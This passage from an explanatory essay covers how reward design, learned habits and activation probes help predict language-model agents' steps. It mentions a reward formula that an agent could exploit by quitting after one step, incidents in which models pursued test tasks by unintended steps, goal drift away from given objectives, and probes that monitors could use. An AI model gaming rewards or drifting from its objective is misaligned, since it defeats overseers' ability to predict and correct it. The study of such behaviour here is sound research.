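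In Wang and colleagues' experiment, however, the robot became faster and more reliable once they added the penalty. This suggests that most of the lost reliability came from how the robot learned, not from an unavoidable conflict between speed and success.

A reward can also discourage useless steps without discouraging long attempts. *CRISP* (2026) describes such a reward for agents that search for information. If the final answer is correct, the agent gets a larger bonus when more of its searches contributed to the evidence. It can make many searches without losing the bonus, as long as they are useful.

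*SCOPE*, *PolicyTrim* and *CRISP* give their bonuses only to successful attempts. vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) uses a different formula for agents that operate phones. Half the reward is the share of the necessary sub-goals the agent reached, and the other half is the number of necessary sub-goals divided by the number of steps taken. For a task with five sub-goals, finishing in 5 steps scores 1 and finishing in 10 scores 0.75.

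Taken literally, this formula gives an agent that quits after one step without reaching any sub-goal a score of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5/1 = 2.5, which is higher than the score of an agent that completes the task perfectly. The developers may well prevent this in practice, for example by capping the second term, but it is safer to reward brevity only after success.

### Rewarding individual steps

Because a reward for short attempts doesn't identify which steps were unnecessary, vivo AI Lab also has a language model rate every action as necessary (+1), harmless but useless (0) or a step off course (−1).

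Such ratings help only if the judge knows what a good step is. On the frozen lake, Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of every move by working back from the goal. Rewarding moves by their value made the agent more reliable when it had few steps available. In a test of software tool calls, they had no exact way to judge each step, and methods that tried to assign credit to individual steps did about as well as outcome rewards.

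Even these exact values included a preference for short routes, because Zhu and colleagues discounted success by 5 per cent for each further move.

A judge's ratings can turn an outcome goal into a history goal. If the judge gives higher ratings for changing a phone setting through one particular menu, the agent may learn to use that menu even when another works equally well. vivo AI Lab doesn't base its reward on a single correct path because most phone tasks have several. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a more limited check on each step, which ends the attempt with a reward of −1 if the agent writes a tool call in the wrong format. This discourages invalid actions without favouring any one valid route.

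### What an objective doesn't mention

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues imagined a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase in the way. If the objective covers only the box, the robot gets the same reward whether or not it breaks the vase. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an objective about one part of the world implicitly gives no weight to the rest. Weld and Etzioni had made a similar point with their examples of the steam roller and the deleted files.

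If walking around a vase takes one more step than knocking it over, a robot rewarded for taking fewer steps has a reason to knock it over. An objective that ignores the vase doesn't by itself give the robot that reason. Adding a penalty for extra steps to an incomplete objective can therefore make the agent's route both easier to predict and more harmful. The designer could also penalize breaking vases, but would then have to think of everything else in the room that the robot might damage.

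In the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, its models likewise pursued test tasks by steps that nobody intended.

### Goals or learned habits?

All of this assumes that a language-model agent's goal is a good starting point for predicting its steps. On a rival view, we should start from its training. A language model first learns to continue text written by people, and further training strengthens the actions that developers reward. On this view, the agent takes whatever step was common or well rewarded in similar situations, and the stated goal is only one feature of the situation.

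Arghal and colleagues found some evidence for this when they added keys to their grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always collected the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still collected it in 17 per cent of attempts. Of the moves that were not on a shortest route, 75 per cent went towards the key. In another test, two routes were equally short but one had a useless key on it, and the agent collected the key in 67 per cent of attempts.

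Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. But the instructions for these grids explained at length how to use a key and stressed that the agent must pick it up before opening a door. The agent may have been responding to that advice, so a better test of the learned association would leave out the advice about keys.

Zhu and colleagues' results also suggest that habits are important. They calculated how improbable the trained model's actions were under the original model. On a scale where higher numbers mean less probable, these actions averaged 12.20, compared with 10.25 for the original model's actions, and the two ranges overlapped substantially. Training therefore seems to have relied mostly on steps that the original model might also have taken. But the trained model's successful attempts, each taken as a whole, were much more probable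 under the trained model than under the original one. An observer who knew the original model's habits could have listed many of the likely steps, but would have had more trouble predicting how the trained model would combine them.

An agent can also seem determined when it is only repeating a habit. Everitt and colleagues took the number of times a model measured a block before answering as a sign of persistence. But some weaker models got stuck repeating the same action, so a high count didn't always mean that a model was trying to be accurate.

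Other results are easier to explain if the agent has a goal. Arghal and colleagues rotated, reflected and transposed their grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the agent's performance. An agent with a simple habit of going right and down would have done much worse when the goal was up and to the left. The trained model's recovery from mistakes also resembles James's frog finding its way round the jar, although it may itself be a habit that training rewarded.

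The two views are compatible if the model has learned a general habit of doing what achieves the goal in its instructions. They make different predictions when a familiar cue points away from the goal, as the useless key did. Even then, with no door to open, 97 per cent of the agent's moves were on a shortest route. The goal and the instruction to be brief therefore predicted most of its moves, while its attraction to the key helped to predict its mistakes and its choice between two equally short routes.

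Predictions based on an agent's goal may also become less reliable during a long task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, studies how agents gradually depart from the objective people gave them. An observer who relies on the original instructions would miss this change.

### Reading a plan before the agent carries it out

Researchers can also look for a plan inside the network. They often use *probes*, small programs trained to extract particular information from the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

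Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct a map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, recorded just before the model began to reason. Their best probe correctly identified the contents of about 70 per cent of the squares and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. Of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent would have been right on the reconstructed map.

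They take this as evidence that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But a wrong move can also fit a wrong map by chance, especially on an open floor, where two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. Overall, the real grid predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the probe's map did (87 per cent against 82.5 per cent).

Another probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that later predictions could not rely on earlier ones. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. It got the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time before reasoning and less often afterwards. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the model's activations encode from the longer route towards the next move.

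Random guessing would get all five moves right only 0.1 per cent of the time. This is a low standard because routes often continue in a straight line, so guessing the same direction five times would probably also beat chance.

Even if a probe finds a plan, the network may not use that information to choose its actions. Arghal and colleagues tested this by copying in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying them into one layer never changed the next move in 456 trials, but copying them into all the layers did. The information that guides the moves may be spread across many layers, but these trials don't show that it includes the plan the probe found.

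Researchers have found clearer evidence of this kind in a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they could read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. This shows that the network used its internal board to predict moves, but it didn't need a plan or a goal for that.

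The same work describes something closer to a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model writes a rhyming couplet, activations that represent possible rhymes for the second line appear at the end of the first. An observer who could read them would have a good idea of how the second line might end, but would still have to predict the rest of the line.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that a probe could read the future position of an agent foraging in a simulated world, as far as 50 to 100 time steps ahead. This fits with the agent planning its route, but a habit could produce the same result. If an agent always walks the same loop, its present state is enough to predict its later position.

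To tell a plan from a habit, researchers could move the food or block the usual path, then check whether the predicted route changes before the agent reaches the obstacle. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that store a goal from those that only appear to have one. People who only want to know an agent's next step may not need to make this distinction. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes probes that read the activations of GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B just before the models decide whether to use a tool. A monitor could use these readings whether the decision comes from a plan or a habit.
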